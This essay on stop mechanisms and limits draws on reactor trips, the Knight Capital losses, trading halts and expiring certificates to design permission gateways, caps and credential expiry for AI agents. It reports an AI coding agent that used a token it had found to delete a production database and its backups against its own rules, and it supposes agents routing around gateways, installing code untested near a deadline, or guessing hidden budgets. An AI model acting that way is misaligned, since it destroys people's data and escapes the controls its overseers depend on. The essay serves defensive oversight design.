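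The agent had a credentials problem in staging, the environment where developers test changes. It tried to fix this by using an access token it had found to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold live data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane criticised Railway for letting one request erase a volume without confirmation, giving tokens broad permissions across environments, and keeping backups on the same volume as the data. Like Salem's second breaker, the backups could fail in the same event as the thing they backed up.

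Crane says the agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had violated. In *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, The Verge advised caution about details that came from the chatbot and added that the company eventually recovered the data. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. But if the list was accurate, the agent had rules against what it did, and nothing enforced them.

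No overseer could have stopped the deletion in time. A monitor that raises an alert after 60 seconds would have been 51 seconds late, even before anyone read the alert. In Perez's analysis of AI incidents, what was missing in cases involving agents was mostly the technical means to stop them, and PocketOS fits that pattern. Permissions for a similar repair job might look like this:

| Action | Default | How the agent gets permission |
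|---|---|---|
| Read or change the test database | Off | Grant at the start of the job |
| Read live records | Off | Grant for named tables |
| Change live records | Off | Grant with a cap on the number of records |
| Delete a volume or backup | Off | A person approves that one deletion |

With these settings the agent could have finished most of the work unattended. Its request to delete the volume would have waited for a person, who could have checked what the volume contained. The storage provider should enforce the same limits on the token, in case the agent finds a route around the gateway.

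The provider can also lengthen the hazard time by changing a setting, which a chemical engineer usually cannot do. If it keeps deleted volumes for seven days before erasing them, and the agent cannot shorten that period, a mistaken deletion still causes an outage, but someone who notices the next morning can restore the data. A delay helps less with payments that must go out at once, and doesn't help with a password the agent has already published, so those actions need a block beforehand.

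The Salem failures also suggest how to test such blocks. After the second failure, the NRC told plants to test the undervoltage trip separately from the shunt trip. A company could likewise ask the gateway to delete a dummy volume, then send the same request straight to the storage provider with the agent's token. Testing only through the gateway won't reveal whether the token can delete everything, because the gateway will block the request first. The log should also record which block stopped each request, so that staff notice when the first has failed and only the second stopped it.

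### When switching off does harm

A reactor can still overheat after the rods are in, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. The plant has to keep cooling it, but the power cut that drops the rods may also stop the pumps. The order of the shutdown steps can matter too. At least one Salem operator questioned the instruction to shut down the turbine before checking that the reactor had tripped, because the turbine helps carry heat away. The NRC required the utility to review the sequence and train its operators in the reasons for it.

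An agent can have a job of this kind, such as controlling the refrigeration in a vaccine store. Suppose the store is kept at 4°C, the vaccines spoil above 8°C, and without cooling the store warms by one degree every 20 minutes. If blocking the agent also stops the compressor, the overseer has 80 minutes to find a replacement. It would be better for an ordinary thermostat to take over as soon as the agent loses permission. The overseer would then have until the thermostat fails, plus 80 minutes.

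For other tasks, no simple device can take over. Stopping an agent that is defending a network during an attack may leave the attacker free to continue, but a faulty agent may do damage of its own if left running. One option is to withdraw only some of the agent's permissions, such as the power to delete files or change passwords. It could keep the power to disconnect a machine, since a person can reconnect it later. Disconnecting a machine that runs something vital could still do harm, so someone has to decide in advance which machines the agent may not disconnect.

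### Interlocks that people work around

Salem may have had a milder version of the wedging of pedals on Sydney's trains. The NRC's consultants found that someone had changed a spring setting on one of Unit 2's undervoltage attachments, possibly because the breaker kept opening when it should not have. Loosening that spring makes unwanted openings less likely but also reduces the force that opens the breaker in an emergency. The consultants did not establish who changed the setting or when.

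The same thing can happen with an agent's permissions. Suppose an agent makes 3,000 requests a day and the gateway blocks 150 legitimate ones, which would tempt staff to grant it full access. If 140 of the 150 are attempts to read the same few harmless tables, permitting those reads leaves ten requests a day for a person to consider, and the agent still can't delete data. Staff will sometimes need a wider override for urgent work. It should expire automatically, like the short-lived credentials many companies already use, and the gateway should record who asked for it and why.

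## Automatic limits on trading: Knight Capital in 2012 and the five-second pause of 2010

Trading software has to be allowed to trade by default, but a firm can limit how much it trades, and an exchange can stop trading when a price moves too far. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital had no working automatic limit. Its computers sent unwanted orders for about 45 minutes, and it lost more than $460 million. On 6 May 2010, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a plunging futures contract for five seconds, after which the price recovered.

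### How Knight lost $10 million a minute

The fault was in a program called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement with the firm, traces the fault to 2003. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. That year, Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped the child orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

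In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. It reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. Power Peg had lost its counter, so it kept sending child orders for customers who already had their shares.

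SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

Staff could have caught the fault before the market opened. From 8:01 am until trading began at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

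When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The account collected positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new position came from. Engineers searched for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers too, and more customer orders set off uncontrolled trading.

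Undoing the latest change is a sensible first thing to try when software misbehaves. It was expensive at Knight because the engineers tried it while the system was still connected to the market. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

### Limits that were not connected to anything

The account where Knight's unwanted positions built up that morning had a limit of $2 million. The positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so at that rate they would have passed the limit in about one second. But Knight had not linked the limit to the software that sent the orders, so exceeding it did not stop them.

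Other limits had gaps. A cap on prices did not apply to the 212 orders, because they arrived before the market opened. Limits on some trading groups did not count orders already on their way to an exchange. One group had strategies that shut down automatically after a certain loss, but no automatic limit covered the whole firm.

If a firm-wide limit had blocked new orders once the unwanted positions reached $100 million, it would have taken effect after about 41 seconds, assuming the positions grew at their average rate. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its final positions, and the same percentage loss on $100 million would have been $7 million. This estimate is rough because the rate varied and a smaller position is easier to sell without moving the price.

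Federal rules already required such a limit. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. Before an order reached the market, automatic checks had to reject it if it would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold, or if its price, size or repetition suggested an error. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

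Knight's staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added safeguards against that mistake but did not review its defences against erroneous orders more broadly. A simple check would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it.

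### Five seconds in Chicago

In 2010 the Chicago exchange paused trading in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 pm New York time on 6 May, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes this description from the official report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

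Tying the fund's sales to trading volume was a poor rate limit, because the limit rose whenever other traders became busier. The sociologist MacKenzie describes in *The Five-Second Pause* how high-frequency trading programs began passing contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading counted as volume, so the fund's program could sell faster even though hardly anyone new was buying. By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

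In such a thin market, *stop orders* can start a chain reaction. A stop order tells the exchange to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level, and that sale may lower the price enough to trigger the next one. Terrence Duffy, executive chairman of the exchange's parent company, gave Congress an example from that afternoon (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010). One stop order for 150 contracts at 1,062 index points pushed the price down to 1,058.25. That triggered another 150 at 1,059, which pushed the price to 1,056.

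The exchange's *stop logic* was designed to interrupt this chain. If triggered stop orders were about to trade outside a set price range, the computer that matched buyers with sellers paused trading in the contract. For the E-mini, the range was six index points either way, or about 0.6 percent. The computer checked the range before completing the trades, so detection, decision and action took almost no time.

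During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but nothing traded. After five seconds an auction set a new starting price, as at the beginning of a trading day. The contract reopened at 1,056.75 and rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

Five seconds is a long time for trading programs that react within milliseconds, and long enough for an attentive person to place an order. The pause let buy orders accumulate while no stop order could push the price lower, and the auction then matched buyers and sellers all at once. The pause hardly reduced the fund's selling. At its average pace until then, the fund's program would have sold about 225 contracts in five seconds, and it still had about 40,000 left to sell. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program kept selling until 2:51, while the price was rising. If the pause helped,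 it was mainly by giving buyers time to return.

Speaking for the exchange, Duffy told Congress that the stop logic had helped the recovery and recommended that other markets adopt it. MacKenzie, an outsider, also concludes that it worked, based on the timing and what market participants said. But Duffy's account mentions renewed buying at 1,056, apparently just before the pause, so the fall may already have been ending. According to the trade association FIA, CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal after the pause, although the number of orders on offer did not recover as quickly. Given the timing, the pause probably helped, but a single event can't show what would have happened without it. An official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US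 plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

The stock market had no such pause, and many shares went on falling for minutes. Some firms' trading systems shut off automatically because prices had moved so far, and at other firms people pressed stop buttons on their screens. Stopping was a safe state for each firm, but with so many stopped at once, the market had almost no buyers. Shares in the consultancy Accenture, which had traded at about $40.50, briefly sold for one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in certain shares, but Duffy argued this made matters worse by sending orders to exchanges with even fewer buyers.

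### Price bands for single stocks

American exchanges responded with a system called limit up-limit down, which sets a price band for each stock and applies it at every exchange. It began as a pilot approved in 2012 and became permanent in 2019. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the band follows the average price over the previous five minutes. It extends 5 percent either way for most large companies and 10 percent for most smaller ones, with wider bands for very cheap shares. If the average is $25 and the band is 5 percent, the stock can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25.

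When the best price offered by sellers falls to the bottom of the band, or the best price offered by buyers rises to the top, a 15-second countdown begins. If other traders fill the orders at that price or their owners cancel them, trading continues. Otherwise the stock pauses for five minutes. In 2025 there were 97,195 countdowns and 10,763 pauses, so the milder first step avoided a pause about nine times in ten. The committee saw no need to adjust the bands.

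Because the band moves with the price, it restrains sudden falls more than slow ones. A stock that fell steadily by 4 percent every five minutes would stay within a 5 percent band and still lose about 39 percent in an hour. A fixed band limits the total fall, and the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) introduces one for overnight trading, expected to start on 6 December 2026. It will generally keep prices within 20 percent of their level the evening before. Reaching the edge of the band will not automatically pause trading in a stock, but the exchange that lists the stock can halt trading for the rest of the night.

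Regulators are still working out how these rules should apply to AI agents. Rule 15c3-5 covers customers who direct their own trades through a broker's connection, so a customer's AI agent should face the same checks when it trades shares. For futures, the CFTC scheduled a panel for 28 October 2026 on whether and how its rules should apply when autonomous agents trade for others (EconoTimes, *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading*, 2026). Its chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*).

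### Caps on spending, speed and records

An AI agent's gateway can cap how much money the agent spends, how many actions it takes each minute and how many records it changes. As with Knight's trading groups, a cap can fail if it ignores actions still in progress. Suppose an agent may spend $500 and the gateway adds up payments as they clear. If the agent places 20 orders of $100 at once, each one passes because the total is still zero, and the company owes $2,000. The gateway should instead set aside $100 as it forwards each order, so that it refuses the sixth, and release the money if a purchase falls through.

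The task often suggests a tighter limit than a general budget. If a company asks an agent to refund 212 customers, the gateway can allow one refund for each customer on the list. A second refund to the same person would then fail even if there was money left in the budget. Knight lacked this kind of check, which would have compared its outgoing orders with its incoming ones.

Like the two kinds of price band, a rate cap and a total cap serve different purposes. A rate cap keeps the damage small while someone investigates. If an agent were limited to ten emails a minute and the engineer from the earlier database example took seven minutes to stop it, it would have sent 70. But if nobody stopped it, it could still send 14,400 in a day. A total cap of 200 would stop it after 20 minutes even if the engineer never noticed.

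When an agent reaches a cap, a short pause is unlikely to be enough. The E-mini's five-second pause was useful because other traders could act in the meantime, but an agent that waits five seconds will probably continue with the same plan. The agent has to stay blocked until a person or a separate program has checked its recent actions against its instructions.

### Harm that a count misses

Counting works best when each action does a small, similar amount of harm. Otherwise a serious mistake can fit well under the cap.

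| What the gateway counts | What it limits | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars paid | Overspending | A free trial that turns into a two-year contract |
| Records changed | Mass overwriting | One change to the bank account that receives customers' payments |
| Messages sent | Spam | One message to a mailing list of 50,000 people |
| Requests made | Overloading a service | One request that deletes a storage volume, as at PocketOS |

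Choosing a better unit for the limit solves some of these problems. The gateway can count recipients instead of messages, or the full cost of a contract instead of the first payment. It can also estimate an action's effect beforehand, much as the stop logic checked the price at which an order was about to trade. For example, many databases can run a deletion provisionally, show that it would remove 40,000 records, and undo it if that is too many.

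A cap in any unit, unless it is zero, would still allow a single email that reveals a password to one outsider. The company has to check such messages before they go out, by having a person approve them or a program search them for passwords. Holding outgoing mail for ten minutes would also give someone a chance to cancel it. But a program may miss a harmful message that contains nothing obviously secret, such as a false accusation against a customer, and people who have to approve every email soon stop reading them.

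### One agent's cap and the whole fleet's

Caps on individual agents can add up to far more than a company can tolerate. Suppose the company in the earlier example runs 40 copies of its database agent, each capped at 200 records, and can repair only 500. All 40 could stay within their caps and together spoil 8,000. Copies of one model with the same mistaken instruction will tend to make the same mistake, so many could fail together. Lowering each cap to 12 would keep the total at 480, but the agents could do very little work.

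A shared limit of 500 for the whole fleet is more flexible, since a busy agent can use what an idle one doesn't need. But it has to take effect quickly, because at ten writes a second each, the agents together make 400 a second and pass 500 in 1.25 seconds. If each agent's gateway reported its count to a central counter every five seconds, 2,000 writes would go through before the first reports arrived. The central counter could instead give out permissions in advance, in batches of ten records, and stop after 50 batches. The fleet could then never exceed 500, however slow the reports were.

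One faulty agent could still use up the shared limit and halt the other 39. If each agent also had its own cap of 100, it would take at least five faulty agents to do this. Correct work also uses up the limit, so the counter should restore permissions once a separate program has confirmed that the changes are right. The limit would then apply only to unchecked changes, which are the ones the company might have to repair. However, the agents could work no faster, on average, than the program can check their changes.

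If an agent can start other agents, everything they do should count towards the cap on the job that created them. Otherwise, a job could escape its cap by creating helpers, each with its own allowance. Power Peg originally followed the same rule, counting every child order towards the customer's order that produced it.

A company's counter cannot include other companies' agents. Suppose 5,000 people each ask their own agent to find an earlier appointment at the same clinic, and each agent sends one email. No agent comes near any sensible cap, but the clinic's staff have 5,000 emails to answer. Only the clinic or its email provider can see the total, so one of them has to set the limit, just as the exchanges that receive everyone's orders apply the price bands.

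## China's stock market circuit breaker of January 2016 and traders who saw it coming

A limit that everyone can see may change people's behaviour before they reach it. In January 2016 China introduced a *market-wide circuit breaker*, which halts trading in all shares when a market index moves too far. Traders knew exactly where the limits were, and the regulator withdrew the rule after four trading days.

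### Two closures in four days

The CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell 45 percent between June and August 2015. The China Securities Regulatory Commission introduced a circuit breaker to prevent another such crash. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, describes its two limits. If the index moved 5 percent from the previous day's close, up or down, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7 percent, it stopped for the rest of the day. The index reached both limits on the rule's first day and again three days later.

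| | Monday 4 January | Thursday 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Market opens | 9:30 am | 9:30 am |
| Index down 5 percent, trading halts | 1:12 pm | 9:42 am |
| Trading resumes | about 1:27 pm | about 9:57 am |
| Index down 7 percent, market closes | 1:33 pm | 9:58 am |
| Trading between the two limits | 6 to 7 minutes | about 1 minute |

Shares had opened lower on the Monday after weak manufacturing figures, and investors expected a ban on sales by major shareholders to end that week. Turnover surged after the first halt and peaked in the final minute before the second, according to Astro Awani's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets*. DW reported that on the Thursday, the market hit the 7 percent limit only one minute after reopening. It was open for about 13 minutes that day.

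The commission suspended the rule the same evening. According to *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, the commission said that the circuit breaker had not worked as expected and had amplified volatility. Some observers thought the limits were too low, since the rule would have suspended trading 20 times the previous summer.

The speed of the second fall does not prove that the rule caused it. Sell orders may have built up during the halt, and a nervous market can fall another 2 percent without a circuit breaker. But the rush to sell in the last minute is what one would expect from traders trying to get out before trading stopped.

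### Why traders sell before a halt

A trader who expects a halt sells early to avoid being locked in, and the sale pushes the price closer to the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

The idea goes back to a 1994 model by the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, which Jian and colleagues summarise. Some traders have to trade for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as needing cash. Without a circuit breaker, they spread their orders over two periods to avoid moving the price too much at once. When the price nears a limit, they bring the later orders forward, which makes prices swing more and a halt more likely.

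Suppose a fund has to sell 1,000 shares today. Selling half now and half in an hour would save it 2,000 yuan over selling everything now. But if the market closes before the hour is up, the fund is left holding the second half, which costs it 20,000 yuan. It should therefore sell everything now if the chance of a closure within the hour is above 10 percent. Its sale lowers the index slightly, which makes a closure more likely. A second fund that would have waited until the chance reached 12 percent may then sell too, even though neither fund has panicked or learned anything bad about the companies.

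Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reached a similar result by a different route. Their model has one stock, a safe bond and two groups of investors, who disagree about how fast the company's dividend will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more of the stock. While the market is open, the price is a weighted average of what the two groups think the stock is worth:

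price = 1 ÷ (share of wealth A ÷ valuation A + share of wealth B ÷ valuation B).

If the optimists own 90 percent of the wealth and value the stock at 100, and the pessimists value it at 98, the price is about 99.8.

Now suppose the market is about to close for the day. Once it closes, the optimists can't sell if the news gets worse, and because they have borrowed money, a large fall could wipe them out. So they have to repay their loans before trading stops, which means selling to the pessimists. The pessimists will pay only 98, so the price drops to 98 even though the pessimists own just a tenth of the wealth. The optimists expect this, so they begin to sell before the price reaches the limit.

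In Chen and colleagues' calibration, which has a 5 percent limit, volatility (the typical size of price swings, at a daily rate) never exceeds about 3.2 percent without a circuit breaker. With one, it reaches 6 percent at the limit if a quarter of the day has passed. If three quarters have passed, it reaches only 4.5 percent, because a halt would lock investors in for less time. Two days in China are too few to test this well, but their timings fit the pattern, since the faster rush came on the morning when a halt would cancel nearly the whole day's trading.

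In the same calculation, the magnet effect is the amount by which a circuit breaker raises the probability that the price will reach the limit within the next 10 or 30 minutes. The effect grows as the price falls, until the limit is so close that the price will almost certainly reach it with or without a circuit breaker. Regulators who choose a limit using data from before the rule existed will therefore underestimate how often it will halt trading, so even the figure of 20 suspensions in the summer of 2015 may be too low.

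The model leaves out panic and the main benefit that supporters expect from a halt, time to gather information. It also assumes that the market stays closed for the rest of the day, so it describes China's 7 percent limit better than the 15-minute halt. The result can reverse if the optimists are rich enough to own the whole stock market without borrowing, in which case a circuit breaker can raise prices and reduce volatility. Even in the main version, the circuit breaker makes daily price ranges above 6 percent rarer and ranges between 4.5 and 6 percent more common.

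### What the Chinese data show

Jian and colleagues looked for the effect in second-by-second records of Chinese index futures. As the index approached the 5 percent limit, they found no increase in ordinary volatility or in the chance that the next move would be downwards, but sudden price jumps became more likely. In the main contract they counted 10 jumps in 624 minutes under the circuit breaker, or 1.6 percent of minutes, against 13 in 2,700 minutes over the previous ten trading days, or 0.5 percent. Traders wanted to trade more as the limit came closer, but the orders available to trade against did not increase.

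January was a worse month than December, which alone could explain the extra jumps. The researchers therefore also checked a period without the rule in which the index moved as much. In that period, the distance to where the limit would have been did not predict jumps. This is better evidence, but it still rests on two occasions when the index approached the limit. The researchers also excluded data from after the first halt on each day, so their result does not cover the rapid fall from 5 to 7 percent.

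### The American halts of March 2020

The United States has had market-wide circuit breakers since 1988. Falls of 7 percent and 13 percent in the S&P 500 share index from the previous close each halt trading for 15 minutes, except from 3:25 pm, 35 minutes before the market closes. A fall of 20 percent at any hour ends trading for the day. The only four halts under these limits came in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The exchanges' review of them, the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), gives exact times.

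| Date | Halt at 7 percent | Time since opening | Lowest point that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | 4 min 13 s | −8.0 percent |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | 5 min 44 s | −9.6 percent |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | 1 s | −12.2 percent |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | 3 h 26 min | −9.8 percent |

The index never fell 13 percent. The group concluded that the evidence did not support a magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent, and it lacked the data to draw a conclusion about 20 percent. It also noted that the index fell 6.07 percent on 11 March and no further.

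Its members came from the exchanges and large trading firms, so they were partly judging their own rule, but other studies had similar findings. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, another industry body, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found higher volatility immediately after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen furthest, and concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

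These four days are a weak test, however. On three of them the index hit the limit within six minutes of opening, after bad news overnight, and on 16 March it took one second, so traders had little chance to watch the limit approach. The low on 16 March is also little evidence about the 13 percent limit, because the final slide began 35 minutes before the close, just as that limit stopped applying. The index approached a limit gradually only on 18 March, in the middle of the day.

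The published version of the model paper, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), reports evidence in the other direction. The researchers used trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey's article for the MIT business school, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market neared a limit, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. Bad news would cause some of this even without a limit. The S&P 500 fell by 6 percent or more on only five days in those years, all in March 2020, so the evidence from very close to the 7 percent limit comes from a single crisis.

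### Why China's rule failed faster

The short distance between China's two limits probably mattered. After the first halt, the Chinese market was 2 percentage points from closing for the day. In the United States, the market was 6 points from another 15-minute pause at that stage and 13 from a closure. The first halt in China therefore also served as a warning that the market might soon shut for the day.

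The United States had made a similar mistake in 1997. On 27 October, the Dow Jones index fell 350 points, or 4.5 percent, which halted trading for half an hour. Trading resumed at 3:06 pm, and 24 minutes later the fall reached the second limit, 550 points, which closed the market for the day. According to the MWCB Working Group, the consensus afterwards was that the limits were too low and too close together, and that the threat of closure may have added to the selling.

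The Chinese market was also more likely than the American one to hit its limit. The S&P 500 had fallen 7 percent within a day only 16 times since 1962, while the CSI 300 would have set off China's rule 20 times in one summer. Hui Chen told Vereckey that limits should be wider in markets where prices normally move more.

### When a known limit brings on the stop

A stop can hasten what it guards against if the people affected can see it coming, would lose something by being caught in it, and bring it closer by acting first. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares this to a bank run. The five-second pause in Chicago gave traders much less reason to rush, because most of them lose very little by being locked in for five seconds.

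Traders may also profit from a known limit. Many Chinese shares have a separate daily price limit of 10 percent. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* describes how large investors push a share up to that limit, which speeds up the rise the limit was meant to restrain, and then sell it at a profit the next day.

Setting the limits further apart is the simplest remedy, but it allows a larger fall before trading stops. After 1997 the American exchanges widened their limits to 10, 20 and 30 percent. In the crash of May 2010 the Dow fell about 9 percent within minutes without triggering a halt, and the exchanges narrowed the limits again.

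Slowing trading gradually would leave traders with less to lose at any one point, because they could still sell, though their orders would take longer. But harmful trading would also continue, and traders may rush to act before the slowdown begins. A mild first step also helps little if a severe one follows closely, as it did in China.

An exchange could instead draw the limit at random. Suppose it lies between 5 and 7 percent, with every value equally likely. When the index is down 5 percent, the next 0.1 point of decline has a 5 percent chance of causing a halt. The chance rises to 10 percent when the index is down 6 percent and 50 percent when it is down 6.8 percent, so the pressure to sell returns near the top of the range. The exchange could keep the chance at 5 percent for every 0.1 point, however far the index falls, but then a further 2-point fall would have about a 36 percent chance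 of causing no halt (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times).

If an exchange keeps the limit secret, firms cannot plan for a halt. Worse, outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange applied its rule or stopped trading to help somebody. Insiders who learn the limit also gain an advantage. The exchange could reduce these problems by giving the limit to an auditor each morning and publishing it each evening.

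Secrecy may not be necessary. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found that trading slowed as prices approached a limit, whether or not the exchange had disclosed it. Since there was no magnet effect in either case, we cannot tell from this result whether secrecy would have helped in China. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), who studied E-mini futures in *Breaking news*, still see a drawback to openness, arguing that regulators must weigh the appeal of simple, transparent rules against the distortions and bad incentives that halts create.

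### Agents with a known budget or deadline

None of these studies tested AI agents, so applying their findings to agents is inference from markets. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database is not an example of the effect, because it was not racing against a limit. An agent has no money of its own to protect, so if it hurries as a limit approaches, the most likely reason is that it has learned to finish tasks and detects that it may not finish this one.

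A deadline and a budget would then have different effects. If an agent has three minutes left and the tests for its new code take four, it might install the code untested. Hurrying makes a mistake more likely, but it does not bring the deadline closer. A budget shared by many agents is more like the Chinese market, because each agent that hurries leaves less for the others.

The fleet's 40 database agents share a limit of 500 unchecked writes and receive permissions in batches of ten. If every agent takes one batch before it needs it, together they hold 400 permissions without changing a record. If each tries to take two batches, the first 25 agents get 20 permissions each and the other 15 get none. The limit still protects the database, but it stops useful work much earlier than necessary. The company could prevent this by granting permissions only for specific writes that are ready to go,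 and cancelling any not used within a few seconds.

Hiding the budget from a single agent is easier to justify than hiding a limit from a whole market. The company can record the number and check afterwards that the gateway applied it, without showing it to the agent. But an agent that doesn't know its budget can't plan around it, and may run out halfway through a change. It may also work out the number from old logs if every job stops at exactly 200 writes. Picking a random limit between 150 and 200 for each job would make it harder to guess, but would lower the average allowance.

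It is usually better to make the stop less disruptive. If the gateway saves the agent's progress and a person can extend the budget the next morning, the agent has less reason to rush. The gateway can also reserve the last 20 writes for undoing or completing a change already under way.

A company can test whether its own agents hurry when they see a limit approaching. It could run the same 200 jobs twice on a copy of its database, with the same budget both times, and show the agent its remaining allowance only in the second round. If the agent skips more checks or packs more records into each write in that round, the displayed limit is affecting its work.

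## Credentials that expire: short-lived certificates, leases and agent tokens

An overseer can limit an agent's time as well as its budget. To use a database or send an email, the agent has to present a *credential*, such as a password, a certificate or an access token (a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission). The overseer can end that access early by cancelling the credential, called *revocation*, which is a command to stop. The overseer can also issue credentials that expire and decide each time whether to renew them, with each renewal serving as permission to continue.

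Revocation can come too late, because someone has to notice the problem and send the cancellation, and then every system that accepts the credential has to receive it. The last step alone can be slow. Alation, a data catalogue company, says in the documentation for a 2024 version of its software that a connector with a revoked certificate typically loses its connection "within the hour", because the software reuses earlier answers about which certificates are valid.

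### Browsers that get no answer

The web has the largest system of expiring credentials. When a browser opens a secure site, the site presents a certificate, in which an organisation called a *certificate authority* confirms that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site. Anyone who steals the private half of the key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires or browsers learn that the authority has revoked it.

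A browser can ask the authority's status server whether a certificate is still good. But one page may load content from dozens of domains, each with its own certificate, and some of the status queries time out. The browser then either keeps the user waiting or gives up on the check, according to *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a rule change by the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common standards. Browsers that give up have usually accepted the certificate anyway. That is a poor default during an attack, because a thief who can redirect a victim to a fake site can often block the status query too.

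Refusing the certificate would stop this thief, but it would also make every site that relied on a status server unreachable whenever that server broke down. Browser makers chose to avoid those outages, so revocation, like a stop button with a cut cable, has no effect when the connection is lost.

A browser can tell whether a certificate has expired without contacting anyone, by comparing the certificate's end date with its own clock. The ballot describes this check as "incredibly reliable" and therefore shortens the maximum certificate lifetime in steps. DigiCert, a certificate authority, lists these steps by date of issue. The table also includes Let's Encrypt's shortest certificates and two calculated consequences.

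| Certificates issued | Longest lifetime | Average exposure after a theft | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days | about 1 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days | about 2 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days | about 4 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 24 days | about 8 |
| Let's Encrypt's short-lived option | 160 hours | 80 hours | about 55 |

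The averages apply if the theft happens at a random moment, revocation has no effect, and the site creates a new key each time it renews its certificate. If the site keeps the old key, the thief can go on using it with the new certificate, which is public.

Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for the schedule in April 2025, five abstained and none opposed it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the only browser makers that voted, also supported it. The 200-day limit is now in force.

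Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, went further in January 2026, when it opened its 160-hour certificates to everyone. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, wrote that revocation is unreliable and that a stolen key could otherwise leave users exposed for up to 90 days. But the short certificates are optional, and McPherrin said there was no plan to make them the default because not every site has automated its renewals. In July 2026 the vast majority of the authority's certificates still lasted 90 days, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. The maximum will fall to 45 days by February 2028.

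Site owners have reason to hesitate before adopting short-lived certificates. Someone can renew a certificate by hand twice a year, but hardly the 55 times a year that a 160-hour lifetime requires. Automatic renewal can fail too, and a short lifetime leaves less time to repair it. If a server tries to renew its 160-hour certificate at the halfway point and fails at six on a Friday evening, staff have until two on Tuesday morning before visitors start to see security warnings. With a 90-day certificate, they would have 45 days.

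### A right that lapses by itself

Computer scientists worked out this trade-off for a different problem in the 1980s. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, studied workstations that kept local copies of files from a central server. A workstation that checked with the server before every read would always have the current version, but the checks would slow the system down. If a workstation could rely on its copy indefinitely, the server would need its approval before changing the file, and a crashed workstation could block the change permanently.

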